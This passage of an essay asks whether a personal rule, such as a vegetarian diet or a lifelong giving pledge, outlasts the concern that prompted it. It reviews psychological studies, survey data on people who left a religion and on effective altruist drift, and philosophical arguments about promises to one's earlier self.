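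This inference should be harder if she can see another explanation for her behaviour. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or a surprise one. On Bem's theory, the promise gave the children a reason for drawing other than liking it. There was weak evidence of a similar effect in San Diego. Among students who already went to the gym regularly, those who had to make eight visits in the month went slightly less often afterwards, while regulars in the other groups went more often. But the eight-visit group included only 11 regulars.

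A commitment device could therefore get in the way of a new motive. If Ruth had agreed at 22 to pay £500 for every steak she ate, she could attribute thirteen years without meat to the fine. Her memory is also an obstacle, because she knows she gave up meat for the sake of pigs, and this explains her record without implying that she cares about anything now. She is more likely to make Bem's inference if her concern faded too slowly for her to notice.

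Other people's questions may matter more than private reflection. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When the researchers asked again later in the session and a week afterwards, people's opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for them. Similarly, if Ruth's nephew asks why she won't eat pork and she gives the first respectable reason she thinks of, that it clogs the arteries, she may believe it by the following week.

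Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing a reason for an action after the fact can be useful. Someone acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable, and then adopts them. The explanation is a fiction, because the action came from a habit, an instinct or a social norm. But these often carry information that the person has never put into words. For example, a man might always boil kidney beans hard because his grandmother did. When a guest asks why, he says that undercooked beans must be bad for you. He had never thought so before, but it is true, and knowing it will help him when he buys a slow cooker, which may not heat the beans enough to make them safe.

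The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that Cushman had picked an unusual kind of rationalisation and so understated the harm. They argued that people more often favour a conclusion for a bad reason and then look for arguments that support it. This makes them more confident without making them better informed.

Even on Cushman's account, an invented reason is only as good as the process that produced the behaviour. The grandmother's recipe had been shaped by what happened to people who ate the beans. Nothing about arteries shaped Ruth's lunches, so she can't learn anything about arteries from her avoidance of pork. She can infer at most that she once had some reason to avoid it, which she already knows. The invented reason may still sustain her rule for years, but it will be fragile because a doctor could quickly refute it.

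### How vegetarians' reasons change

Vegetarians are a good test of this because people give up meat for different reasons. Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess studied them in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997). They used "moralization" to mean the process by which something morally neutral acquires moral weight, turning a preference into a value. Compared with people who avoided meat for their health, those who avoided it on moral grounds found it more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and rejected a wider range of animal foods. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the two groups liked meat about equally.

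This study compared different people, so it could not show anyone's reasons changing. Nick Fox and Katie Ward came closer in a 2008 study of an online message board, in which they questioned 33 participants and interviewed 18 of them further. Health and the treatment of animals were the main motives. Many people seemed to have added reasons to the one they started with, and these helped to sustain the diet or made it stricter. They typically added concern for the environment later, and only one person had become a vegetarian mainly because of it.

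A 2013 survey by Sarah Hoffman and colleagues suggests that complete switches are less common. Of 292 vegetarians, 58 had started for their health and 234 for ethical reasons. At the time of the survey, 49 gave health as their main reason and 232 gave ethics. Switches in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals, but the figures don't suggest a large shift from one motive to the other.

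Both studies are limited as evidence about Ruth's case because they included only people who were still vegetarians. Someone who lost her first reason before finding a second would probably have gone back to eating meat, so she would not have been in either study. The studies show that vegetarians pick up new reasons over time, but not how often they do so before losing the first one.

Disgust may be the most promising new motive for someone like Ruth, because it reduces the craving itself. In the earlier calculation, a strong desire for steak overcame her lentil habit, but if steak revolts her, even a weak habit will be enough. Daniel Fessler and colleagues found in 2003 that moral vegetarians were not especially squeamish in general. They concluded that the moral belief probably produces the disgust at meat, rather than a disposition to disgust producing the belief. Matthew Feinberg and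 colleagues (2019) followed people through courses about the suffering of farm animals. Participants were more likely to start seeing meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel disgust or guilt, or if they connected it with a principle they already held. So the influence may run both ways. Elisa Becker and Natalia Lawrence (2021) found that people whose disgust at meat changed over several months tended to change how much meat they ate as well, but this does not show which change came first.

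None of these studies followed people who had lost their concern for animals, so we can't tell from them whether the disgust would outlast it. Allport gives a reason to think it could. He cites the autobiography of a man whose intense phobia went back to a frightening encounter with a locomotive in childhood. The man could explain perfectly well why he had been afraid then, but this did not cure him. Ruth might likewise know that her revulsion came from a belief she no longer holds and still refuse the food.

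### Turning a rule into a value on purpose

In the cases so far, people acquired the new reason by accident. Some effective altruists have argued that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should sometimes acquire one deliberately by coming to value certain useful rules for their own sake.

Suppose two excellent surgeons both refuse to kill a patient whose organs could save five others. The first finds the idea unthinkable, while the second has calculated that the risk of discovery is too great and that the scandal would do more harm than the organs would do good. Most people would rather have the first surgeon operate on them, because the second might miscalculate, or might one day correctly conclude that nobody would find out. If patients can tell the two apart, the second surgeon will lose their trust and the good he could have done with it. He therefore has a consequentialist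 reason to become someone who simply won't kill patients.

One critic asked why he shouldn't just pretend. Defenders answered that people talk about their moral views and are fairly good at reading one another. Someone who hates lying gets angry when she is lied to, and that anger is hard to fake. Another critic was unpersuaded, because a consequentialist may be just as upset by the harm a lie or a murder would do.

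The more serious difficulty is that nobody can adopt a value at will. Critics compared the proposal to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. The wager offers no evidence that God exists, so even someone who accepts it may be unable to believe. Similarly, the surgeon can see that an absolute horror of murder would be good for business without coming to feel it.

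Pascal advised behaving like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Allport thought that something similar happens all the time. He describes a professional hostess who grows fond of a role that once irked her and is unhappy without it, and a young mother who looks after an unwanted baby for fear of the neighbours and comes to love it. Although a person can't choose a value directly, she can choose to do things that tend to produce it. This is unreliable, though, since most people in the gym experiments who acted like keen exercisers for a month did not become keen exercisers.

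The drawback is that if the surgeon succeeds, he will refuse to break the rule even in the rare case where breaking it would be best. The plan works only if he cannot undo the change whenever that seems convenient.

The argument from trust gives little support to a rule about diet, because few people need to know whether Ruth might secretly eat meat. But at 22 she could use the same method to protect her rule against a later change in her values. Suppose her concern for animals has a 30 per cent chance of fading by the time she is 35. If she can also learn to value being a vegetarian for its own sake, and this has the same chance of fading, the chance of losing both is only 9 per cent, provided that they fade independently. But if she is proud of being a vegetarian because she thinks it spares animals, the pride will probably fade with the concern. A love of cooking or a disgust at meat would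 be safer, because neither depends on her concern for animals.

### Whether it is still the same rule

Suppose Ruth finds a new reason, and at 35 she avoids all meat to protect her heart. Her rule is still worded the same way. In Bratman's terms she may even have the same policy, since she has never stopped intending to abstain and only her reason has changed. Her friends would say that she had kept her rule.

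But "no meat" was a heuristic, and it now stands in for a different judgement. This makes no difference until she considers an exception. Her doctor might tell her that chicken is fine and that she need only worry about red and processed meat. She would then have no health reason to avoid chicken, but allowing it is close to the worst exception she could make for animal welfare, her original reason. If a cow provides about 1,500 portions and a chicken about ten, a portion of beef a week would use up one cow in 29 years. A portion of chicken a week would use up about five birds every year, and they may well have lived in worse conditions than the cow.

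The two reasons also conflict over a half-eaten steak that a friend is about to throw away. At 22, Ruth could have finished it with a clear conscience because doing so would have made no difference to any animal, but at 35 she should leave it on the plate.

How she should view this at 22 depends on what she wants from the rule. Any new reason will do if she wants to be a vegetarian all her life, but if she wants fewer animals to suffer, she should hope for one whose mistakes don't harm animals. Disgust would serve her better than concern for her health, since it would probably put her off chicken as well as beef, and no animals would be harmed if it also put her off the leftover steak. But disgust would not lead her to extend the rule. If she learned at 40 that hens on egg farms suffer more than beef cattle, only her old concern for animals would give her a reason to stop buying eggs.

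Even with a new reason to avoid meat, it is also uncertain whether Ruth is still bound by her original decision. A neighbour who has the same weak heart and has always eaten meat has just as much reason to give it up as Ruth has to keep avoiding it. Ruth's decision at 22 may explain why she finds avoiding meat easier, but her heart condition is what gives her the reason to do so.

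## What people keep doing after their convictions change

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people lost interest in a snack or a few points. Researchers do not seem to have followed anyone like Ruth from when they chose a rule until after they stopped caring about its purpose. The closest evidence is about people who left a religion and people who promised to give away part of their income.

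### What a good test needs

To find out whether Ruth's rule outlasted her concern, a researcher would have to record how much she cared about animals and what she ate, at 22 and again at 35. The two measurements must be independent. If the researcher judged concern by diet, every vegetarian would count as still caring, and the researcher could never find a rule that had outlived its motive.

The researcher would also need someone to compare Ruth with, because some people eat little meat without a rule. The best comparison is a woman who cared as much as Ruth did at 22 and lost her concern just as completely, but never adopted a rule. If both women eat meat twice a month at 35, the rule is making no difference. Finally, Ruth must have chosen the rule herself, since a practice she grew up with might last for other reasons.

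### Giving and volunteering after leaving a religion

Religious people often give to charity and volunteer, so researchers can check whether those who leave their religion keep doing so. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) compared people who were religious, people who used to be and people who never had been. The first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom had left a religion. In all three places, religious people rated themselves as the most helpful to others and people who had never been religious rated themselves as the least helpful, with those who had left in between. The order was the same for how much people wanted everyone in a group to do well rather than to come out ahead themselves.

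The second study, with 1,626 people from the same countries, measured behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and could volunteer for another survey lasting five to fifteen minutes. People who had left a religion donated less than religious people but more than those who had never been religious. Among those who volunteered, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups, so the religious residue was clearer for money than for time.

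Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, objects that participants answered questions about their religious identity first, which may have reminded former believers of what their religion taught about generosity. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to matter because the questionnaire covered many other subjects, but Young is not convinced that this rules the problem out.

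A more serious difficulty is that these two studies compared different people at one time. Suppose everyone's generosity, scored from 0 to 10, never changed. A hundred people from religious families average 6, and people from other families average 4. Thirty of the hundred, mostly the less generous ones, later leave their religion. Those thirty average 5, so the seventy who remain average 6.4. A survey would find averages of 6.4, 5 and 4, the pattern Van Tongeren and colleagues found, even though nobody's generosity had changed.

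An average in the middle is also weak evidence about individuals. The people who left would still average 5 if half scored 6, like the families they came from, and half scored 4, like people who had never been religious.

The third study used an annual survey of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017, with 31,604 participants. Volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among others. From one year to the next, volunteers who left their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

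This comes closer to a proper test, because it shows what the same people did before and after they left, but it needs a comparison with people who stayed religious. Suppose ten religious volunteers lose their religion in a year and seven of them are still volunteering at the next survey. If seven in ten volunteers who stayed religious also continued, leaving made no difference, but if nine in ten did, leaving tripled the rate at which people stopped volunteering. Volunteers who were never religious matter too. Young points out that many non-religious people volunteered, and that being a volunteer may be an important part of how someone sees herself, whatever she believes about God.

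### What remains and what goes

Whether people who leave a religion keep doing good works depends on which motives they lose. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021), by Philip Schwadel, Sam Hardy and colleagues, addresses this with a survey that followed young Americans for ten or eleven years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. It compares their scores on Schwartz's values according to how their religious affiliation had changed.

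People who had left a religion cared more about security, conformity and tradition than people who had never been religious, but less than those who had stayed. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that benevolence followed a similar pattern, but the difference between people who had left and people who had never been religious was not statistically significant. According to Gayman (2021), in *'Residue effect'*, people who had left also cared more about self-direction, pleasure and achievement than the never religious. The researchers speculate that people who had left were enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted.

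Former believers gave more to Save the Children than people who were never religious, but were not significantly more benevolent. This is only weak evidence that the practice of giving outlasted the value behind it, because the two results come from different samples and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. In Van Tongeren's first study, former believers described themselves as more helpful than the never religious did, which suggests that some of the value remained along with the giving.

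A former religion's influence on people's morals seems to fade with time. *Religious Identity and Morality* reports three studies, with 312, 957 and 2,071 participants, of how strongly people endorse five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. People who had left a religion mostly fell between religious people and people who had never been religious, although they valued fairness about as much as religious people did. The longer ago they had left, the more their morals and values resembled those of never-religious people.

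Some of this fading may be due to the age at which people left religion. In a sample of people who are all about 25, those who left longest ago also left youngest, so they had fewer years of religion behind them. Still, one would expect fading if the residue depended on old friends or memories of sermons. A habit need not fade this way, because each time the person acts on it, the habit is renewed.

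Political opinions show no residue of former religious belief. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. In the six samples of adults, former believers were more liberal than religious people, and in the pooled data they were also more liberal than people who had never been religious. The other two samples were of adolescents and young adults followed over time. In one of them, leaving a religion predicted a later move to the left.

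So people who leave a religion do not just keep a weaker version of everything it gave them. Someone who leaves because she objects to her church's politics may end up further from them than a person who was never taught them. This suggests that how Ruth loses her concern for animals matters. If it fades, she may keep some of her old habits, but if she comes to see her vegetarianism as a sanctimonious phase, she may eat meat more eagerly than someone who never gave it up.

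### Why religion is an imperfect comparison

People who leave a religion do not always lose the convictions that went with it. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, describes a study by Schwadel of Americans with no religious affiliation, who now make up nearly a third of the population. Those who believe in God are much more likely than the others to share the policy preferences of people who belong to a religion. A woman who stops calling herself a Catholic, but still prays and thinks she owes something to the poor, keeps volunteering for the same reason as before.

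Even someone who becomes an atheist has mainly changed her mind about what exists. Her change is closer to Ruth learning that abstaining does nothing for animals than to Ruth ceasing to care about them. If a former believer keeps helping at a food bank because she still wants people to eat, the practice still serves its purpose. A better parallel would be someone who gave away a tenth of her income only because God commanded it, and who carried on after she stopped believing in him. Surveys that ask only whether people have left a religion cannot identify her. *Dimensions of Religiosity, Religious Residue, and the Philanthropy of the Formerly Religious* (2026) is more promising because it treats beliefs, values and practices as separate dimensions when it examines giving and volunteering by people who have left.

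Social ties could also keep the practices going. If a woman stops believing, her religious husband and friends may go on asking her to help. PsyPost's *Scientists use cutting edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts* describes a study that estimated what would happen in New Zealand if people attended services regularly, or if nobody attended. It estimated that regular attendance would increase charitable behaviour, and that an end to services would slightly reduce volunteering, with an unclear effect on donations. The small drop in volunteering doesn't show that generosity outlasts churchgoing, because New Zealand is fairly secular and ending services wouldn't change most people's week. The effect could still be large for the few who attend every Sunday.

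Schwadel's youth survey also included a small group who had grown up without a religion and then joined one. They valued security even more than people who had been religious throughout. Schwadel could not tell whether they had learned to value security from their new religion or had joined it because they already did.

Most religious practice is not a chosen rule. Lim and Wiertz (2024), in *Civic Lessons That Last?*, note that much of the recent decline of religion in the United States comes from people who were raised in a religion and left it as they grew up. A ten-year-old whose parents take her to serve soup at the church has not decided to do it for a reason of her own. Some believers do choose rules, such as what to give up for Lent or whether to tithe from their first salary, but these surveys did not identify them separately. Converts who later leave would be more like Ruth, since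 they decided to take up their practices, but a survey of this kind would include very few of them.

### Savoie's acquaintances

Members of the effective altruism movement did choose their rules, and many can say exactly when. In 2018, Savoie counted how many of the people he had met in his first year in the movement were still as committed about five years later. He included only people who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had taken some action such as running a local group, and had kept in close enough touch that he knew what became of them.

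He divided them into a 50 per cent group and a 10 per cent group. The labels referred to the share of income a person might give, but he was estimating how large a part altruism played in their lives. Someone who worked long hours for a charity and made most decisions with it in mind belonged to the 50 per cent group, whatever she donated. After five years, nine of the 16 people in the 50 per cent group and eight of the 22 in the 10 per cent group were still in their original group, and nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher one.

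In total, 17 of the 38 (45 per cent) had stayed at their level. The rate was higher in the more committed group, at 56 per cent against 36, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance. Even with a random sample of this size, the true figure for the movement could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent, and this sample was not random. Savoie suspected that he had made friends with the more dedicated members and lost touch with those who left, which would make his count too high.

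A reader of his post tried the same exercise with the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's original 2011 team, and judged that about three quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. Others thought founders were bound to be unusually committed. The reader replied that the team members had only been students and volunteers at the time, and that friendships in the movement had mattered a great deal. Two years later, the number still highly dedicated had hardly changed, although one person had drifted away and another had come back.

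Savoie called his subject value drift, but he counted changes in behaviour. Many of the people he asked mentioned events such as starting work, moving to another city, marrying or having children, which need not have changed their values. Most of those who drifted had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. They were wrong about what they would do, and they might also have been wrong about what they would care about.

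### What members think keeps them going

Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 effective altruists for her undergraduate thesis to find out why people drift. Fifteen said they would leave the movement if they lost their connection with it, for example by moving away from a city with an active group, quarrelling with other members or losing a job at one of its organisations. Twelve mentioned competing values, such as family or comfort. Ten said they took part in activities such as reading about the movement or going to local meetings, and most interviewees thought such involvement helped to prevent drift.

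Fewer people mentioned other protections. Five limited how much they gave or worked so they wouldn't burn out. Four thought they were the kind of person who keeps commitments. One of these had become vegan as soon as she decided to and had stayed vegan for several years. Another had been giving a tenth of her income for ten years. Jurczyk also suggests that openness to new ideas may help, because nine people had changed the causes they worked on and were still in the movement. But she saw no clear difference in openness between those who had drifted and those who had not.

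These opinions about what protects people from drifting come from 18 participants, of whom only three felt that they had drifted and none had left. Jurczyk asked participants to put her in touch with people who had withdrawn, but only two of those people agreed to an interview, and both turned out to be still quite involved. She also suspects that some answers about the value of taking part repeated advice her interviewees had read in the movement's online articles.

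The interviews help separate two changes that a count would lump together. Jurczyk distinguishes losing a value from ranking it lower than before. One participant was willing to give more than a tenth of his income, but not at his children's expense. If he later gave less because he had another child, he might still care about poor strangers as much as before. Ruth's change is more complete, since at 35 she no longer cares about animals at all.

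If the fifteen are right about themselves, however, whether people keep a giving rule often depends on who is around them, so someone who still cares might stop giving after moving to another city.

### How long people report keeping a pledge

Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes charitable giving, has far more data. It asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income, for life, to highly effective charities. They can donate through its website or report donations made elsewhere. For *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025), the organisation looked at people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023 and calculated how many recorded any donation in each year afterwards. The results fitted this formula, where t is the number of years since the pledge:

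percentage recording a donation = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

The percentage starts at 59.4 and falls towards a floor of 27.8, closing 48 per cent of the remaining gap each year.

| Years since pledging | Pledgers recording a donation, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 28% |

About four in ten pledgers recorded no donations even in their first year, when few of them can have had time to stop caring. Most of the later decline in recording came within three years. Those who kept recording gave about $8,500 a year on average, and this amount stayed steady among recent pledgers. An earlier evaluation found that average giving across all pledgers held up over time because larger gifts from those who stayed made up for those who left. Whitfield attributes part of that result to people who pledged between 2009 and 2012, whose giving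 grew, unlike that of later pledgers.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, concludes that people drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, so the table is probably too optimistic. It also finds that those who stay give more over time.

Pledgers need not report their donations, so someone with no recorded donations may still be giving. The organisation therefore surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 28 of the 48 respondents said they had given to highly effective charities. Whitfield doubted that the respondents were typical and contacted 50 people who had not replied, following up with some on LinkedIn. All six who named a figure said it was zero. Two others said they had donated but did not say how much.

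Whitfield infers that only about 5 per cent of the people without records had given to highly effective charities. About 65 per cent of earlier pledgers had no record for 2023, so roughly 40 per cent of all pledgers would have given that year. The estimate rests on very few replies and leaves out donations to charities that the organisation does not consider highly effective. Someone who had switched her giving to a local hospice could truthfully answer that she had given nothing to highly effective charities.

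Donations can also go on being recorded after the giving has stopped. Pledgers could enter a regular donation once, and the system counted it until they cancelled it. Such entries made up about 20 per cent of the pledge donations recorded for 2023 and 2024. Whitfield's preliminary estimate is that removing the doubtful ones from earlier years could reduce the predicted lifetime total of recorded donations by 20 per cent or more. The organisation now counts a regular donation only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past twelve months.

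The 2026 evaluation found that people who had made a trial pledge, a promise to give for a limited period, before the lifelong one were much more likely to stay. A year of practice may have made giving routine or shown them that they could live on less. But the trial also lets people who dislike giving discover this and go no further. In the earlier evaluation, only about one trial pledge in ten led to a lifelong pledge, so those who went on were a highly selected group. To separate the effect of practice from that of selection, the organisation would have to randomly assign willing people to start with either a trial or the lifelong pledge.

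### Why the totals cannot settle the question

Even if Giving What We Can had perfect records showing that 30 of every 100 pledgers were still giving after five years, it could not tell from them whether people keep a pledge after losing their motive for it. In the invented example below, half of the pledgers in each case have stopped caring.

| | Still care (50 people) | No longer care (50 people) | Total still giving |
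|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge depends on concern | 30 give | 0 give | 30 |
| The pledge does not depend on concern | 15 give | 15 give | 30 |

In the first case, people who stop caring always abandon the pledge. In the second, they are as likely to give as people who still care. The total is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure what people care about.

The organisation also cannot assume that people who stop giving have stopped caring. Most of those who answered Whitfield's second survey said they intended to give in future or had no income. People can still identify with a pledge they are not keeping. In the movement's surveys from 2017 and 2018, about 40 per cent of those who called themselves members of Giving What We Can reported donations too small to meet its pledge. Missing income, retirement and a habit of saving up donations for one large gift did not fully explain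 this.

If a public, lifelong promise were enough by itself to keep most people giving whatever happened to their motives, far more than 30 per cent should still be giving after five years. But the figures don't show how many of that 30 per cent have lost their concern, so we can't tell whether Ruth would be among them.

### A study that could tell

A better study would recruit people who are about to adopt a rule and follow them for at least ten years. Giving What We Can gained about 900 new lifelong pledgers in 2024 alone, so finding enough people should be possible. The researchers would need independent evidence of behaviour, such as bank statements for donors or shopping receipts for vegetarians, and permission at the start to keep collecting it. Otherwise the researchers, like Jurczyk, would lose the people who had drifted.

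Researchers would have to measure concern for the specific thing the rule was meant to help, not kindness in general. Asking people would not be enough, because a woman who still avoids meat may infer from her own behaviour that she must care about animals. Researchers could instead give her a choice that the rule does not cover, such as how to divide £20 in private between herself, an animal charity and a children's hospital. For people with a giving pledge, the test would have to involve something other than money, such as how long they choose to watch a film about the people their donations help.

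The crucial comparison is between people who lose their concern after adopting a rule and people who lose it without ever having adopted a rule. People who adopt rules may already be more disciplined, so the researchers should recruit people who are considering a rule, invite a random half to adopt it and ask the rest to decide case by case.

Suppose that 30 per cent of people with a rule go on abstaining after they stop caring, compared with 15 per cent of people without one. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 120 people in each group who had stopped caring. If 30 per cent of participants stop caring within ten years, the researchers would have to start with about 400 people in each group, or 800 in each if they expect half to drop out.

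Even with random assignment, the rule could look weaker than it is. If following a rule helps keep concern alive, the people who lose their concern despite having a rule may be those who cared least in the first place. They would then give up more easily than the people they are compared with. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who cared equally at the start.

The researchers would also have to be careful about how often they asked. Asking Ruth every year whether she still cares about animals could, like her nephew's question, make her reconsider a rule that would otherwise have lasted. They could hide the question among many others, and ask a random part of the sample only at the beginning and the end. If those people kept their rules longer than those asked every year, it would be good evidence that rules last partly because nobody asks about them.

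## Whether an earlier self's rule gives a later self a reason

Ruth would be making a mistake by dropping her rule at 35 only if her decision at 22 gave her some reason to keep abstaining. No study of how long rules last could show whether it did. Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman is the best-known attempt to show that an earlier self can have a claim against a later one.

### The nobleman and his wife

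The nobleman is a young socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and makes it revocable only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

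Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks the nobleman's wife might plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her from her promise. Normally, a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can refuse when he begs for one, but only because addiction is clouding his judgement. The nobleman's judgement is not clouded, so his wife can think that her promise still holds only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised.

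Parfit's theory of personal identity provides such a sense. He thinks a person's survival consists of overlapping psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and involves no deeper fact. When these connections have become very weak, Parfit thinks we can speak of an earlier self and a later self. The wife's promise is then like a promise to a man, now dead, to help his children, in that nobody alive can waive it.

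People could abuse talk of past selves. For example, a man who robbed a bank this morning might blame the robbery on one. Parfit accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, but he thinks the wife sincerely believes that the young man she married is gone.

Even if Parfit is right, the obligation falls on the wife. His theory gives the nobleman less reason to stick to his old plans, because weaker connections also weaken a person's own commitments. Parfit's earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* suggests that a later self might not be bound by an earlier self's commitments. He points out that you can promise to help a friend and all her later selves, but you can't so easily promise that all your own later selves will help her, because nobody can make a promise for someone else. So if Ruth at 22 had made her sister promise never to cook her a steak, the sister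 might still have to refuse thirteen years later, while Ruth could order one at a restaurant.

### Doubts about the story

Robert Adams agrees that the nobleman's wife may have some obligation, but doesn't agree that it depends on an earlier self having disappeared. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) reverses the politics of Parfit's example. A young arch-conservative couple are disgusted by landowners who give land to their peasants. The husband arranges that he can't give any away without his wife's signature, and she promises to refuse it if liberal ideas ever corrupt him. Years later, both have become liberals and want to give the land away. Adams thinks she should feel free to sign, although her husband has changed as much as Parfit's nobleman did.

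Parfit could reply that the promise never bound the wife because it was wicked, or that her earlier self's promise does not bind her because she has changed too. Adams answers both replies by imagining that she made the promise to her father-in-law, who was kind to his family and has since died. He thinks she would then feel some obligation to refuse, even if the good of the peasants outweighed it. The promise is just as wicked and she has changed just as much, but her husband is still there to release her and her father-in-law is not, so a change of ideals is not the same as a death.

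Adams suspects that readers side with Parfit's young nobleman because they share his ideals, as his wife still does. For her, signing would betray something that gives their life together its meaning, so her promise was more like a solemn vow. Parfit's wording supports this suspicion. The young man asks his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self" in the earlier essay, but "only as his corrupted later self" in the book. There is also some experimental support, since Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more willing to say that a man was no longer the same person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind.

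Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit breaks his own rule. If one self cannot commit another, the young man has no right to give away land that only his later self will inherit. His wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her promise may have lapsed. Beck adds that if the young husband has in effect died, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

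Beck's objection about the inheritance also applies to Ruth. At 22 she could give away her savings, but if her older self is someone else, she had no more right to decide what that person eats than what her neighbour eats.

### A promise to oneself

Ruth might have promised herself at 22 that she would never eat meat again. Philosophers have long doubted whether such a promise can create an obligation. Anyone who is owed money can cancel the debt, so if Ruth owed herself £5, she could let herself off whenever she liked, and it is hard to see that she would owe anything. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about rulers and their own laws: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

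The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the modern version, which is due to Marcus Singer. He relied on three premises:

- If Ruth has a duty to someone, that person has a right against her.
- Anyone who has a right can give it up and so release the other person.
- Nobody can release herself from a duty.

It follows that Ruth has no duties to herself. Singer thought that people who talk about promising themselves something are only expressing their resolve to do it. Anita Allen replied that we have no reason to doubt that they mean what they say.

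The most popular answer, which many followers of Kant give, is that some duties to oneself cannot be waived because they don't come from an agreement. Although Ruth can cancel a debt, she can't stop being a person who deserves respect. This may well be true, but it doesn't support her rule, because a duty that doesn't depend on an agreement doesn't depend on what she decided one evening at 22 either. She would have had it anyway. Paul Schofield's version even counts against some ways of enforcing the rule, such as the nobleman's arrangement, because he argues that people owe it to their future selves not to hamper their later choices.

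Others accept that people can release themselves. Daniel Muñoz argues in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) that this is coherent, because a debt that a friend could cancel is still a debt until she cancels it. On this view, Ruth at 35 would wrong herself if she ate a steak without considering her promise, but she could first decide to release herself from it.

Rosati's *The Importance of Self-Promises* describes a further worry that promises to oneself would be pointless even if they were possible. According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, she answers that they affirm a person's authority over her own life. This gives Ruth a good reason not to break her promises casually. But she also exercises that authority when she ends a promise after thinking it over, so it can't require her to keep the promise for life.

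Another way to avoid the paradox is to treat the promise as one that Ruth made to her earlier self, who is no longer there to waive it. But if Ruth at 35 is the same self as Ruth at 22, she can waive it now, and if she is a different self, she never made the promise.

It doesn't help much to say that she is partly the same. Suppose that c measures how closely connected the two selves are, from 0 to 1. The promise has strength c, because a less connected self is less bound by it, and her attempt to release herself removes a fraction c of that strength. What remains is

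c × (1 − c),

which is never more than a quarter. It reaches a quarter when c is 0.5, and it is zero both for someone who has not changed at all and for someone who has changed completely. The formula is only one way to combine the two effects, and Beck thinks it is anybody's guess how they would balance. But any sensible formula would give zero at both ends.

A promise to someone else is different. If Ruth had given her word to a dying aunt, or if ten colleagues had pledged a tenth of their income because she pledged hers, she would still be bound after she stopped caring about the cause, because other people would have a claim on her. They would have that claim even if she had never cared.

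### Fairness to earlier selves

Richard Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim on the present self even without a promise. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he proposes that we treat a person as a group of her selves at different times. The present self makes decisions for the whole group until the next self takes over. She should therefore consider what her future selves will value, because they will live with the results. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is.

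Pettigrew combines these values by taking a weighted average. Suppose that Ruth at 22 thought keeping the rule was 10 points better than dropping it. At 35 she thinks dropping it is 4 points better, and she expects to go on thinking so. If her earlier self gets a weight of w and all her other selves share the rest, she should keep the rule if

10w > 4(1 − w),

which means that w has to be more than about 0.29. If she hardly likes steak and thinks dropping the rule is only 1 point better, a weight of just over 0.09 is enough.

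The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew gives people a lot of freedom to choose them. Suppose every year of Ruth's life from 22 to 81 counted equally, and she cared about animals for the first twelve of those sixty years. Her earlier self would get a weight of 0.2, so she should keep the rule if she is nearly indifferent to steak but not if she likes it. But Pettigrew does not require equal weights, because they could lead someone to make decisions that have little to do with what she cares about now. It is also unclear how to compare ten points of concern at 22 with four points of appetite at 35.

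Pettigrew argues that we should give weight to our past selves' wishes out of gratitude. He imagines a woman whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her. The woman is unsure whether to go to university, and it seems reasonable for her to be swayed by her grandmother's wish that she go. He compares her to a young woman who spent years practising music and studying, then suddenly lost interest in music and wanted to become a physicist. Her past selves' hard work earned her an offer to study physics, so he thinks she owes it to them to give some weight to their wish for a life in music.

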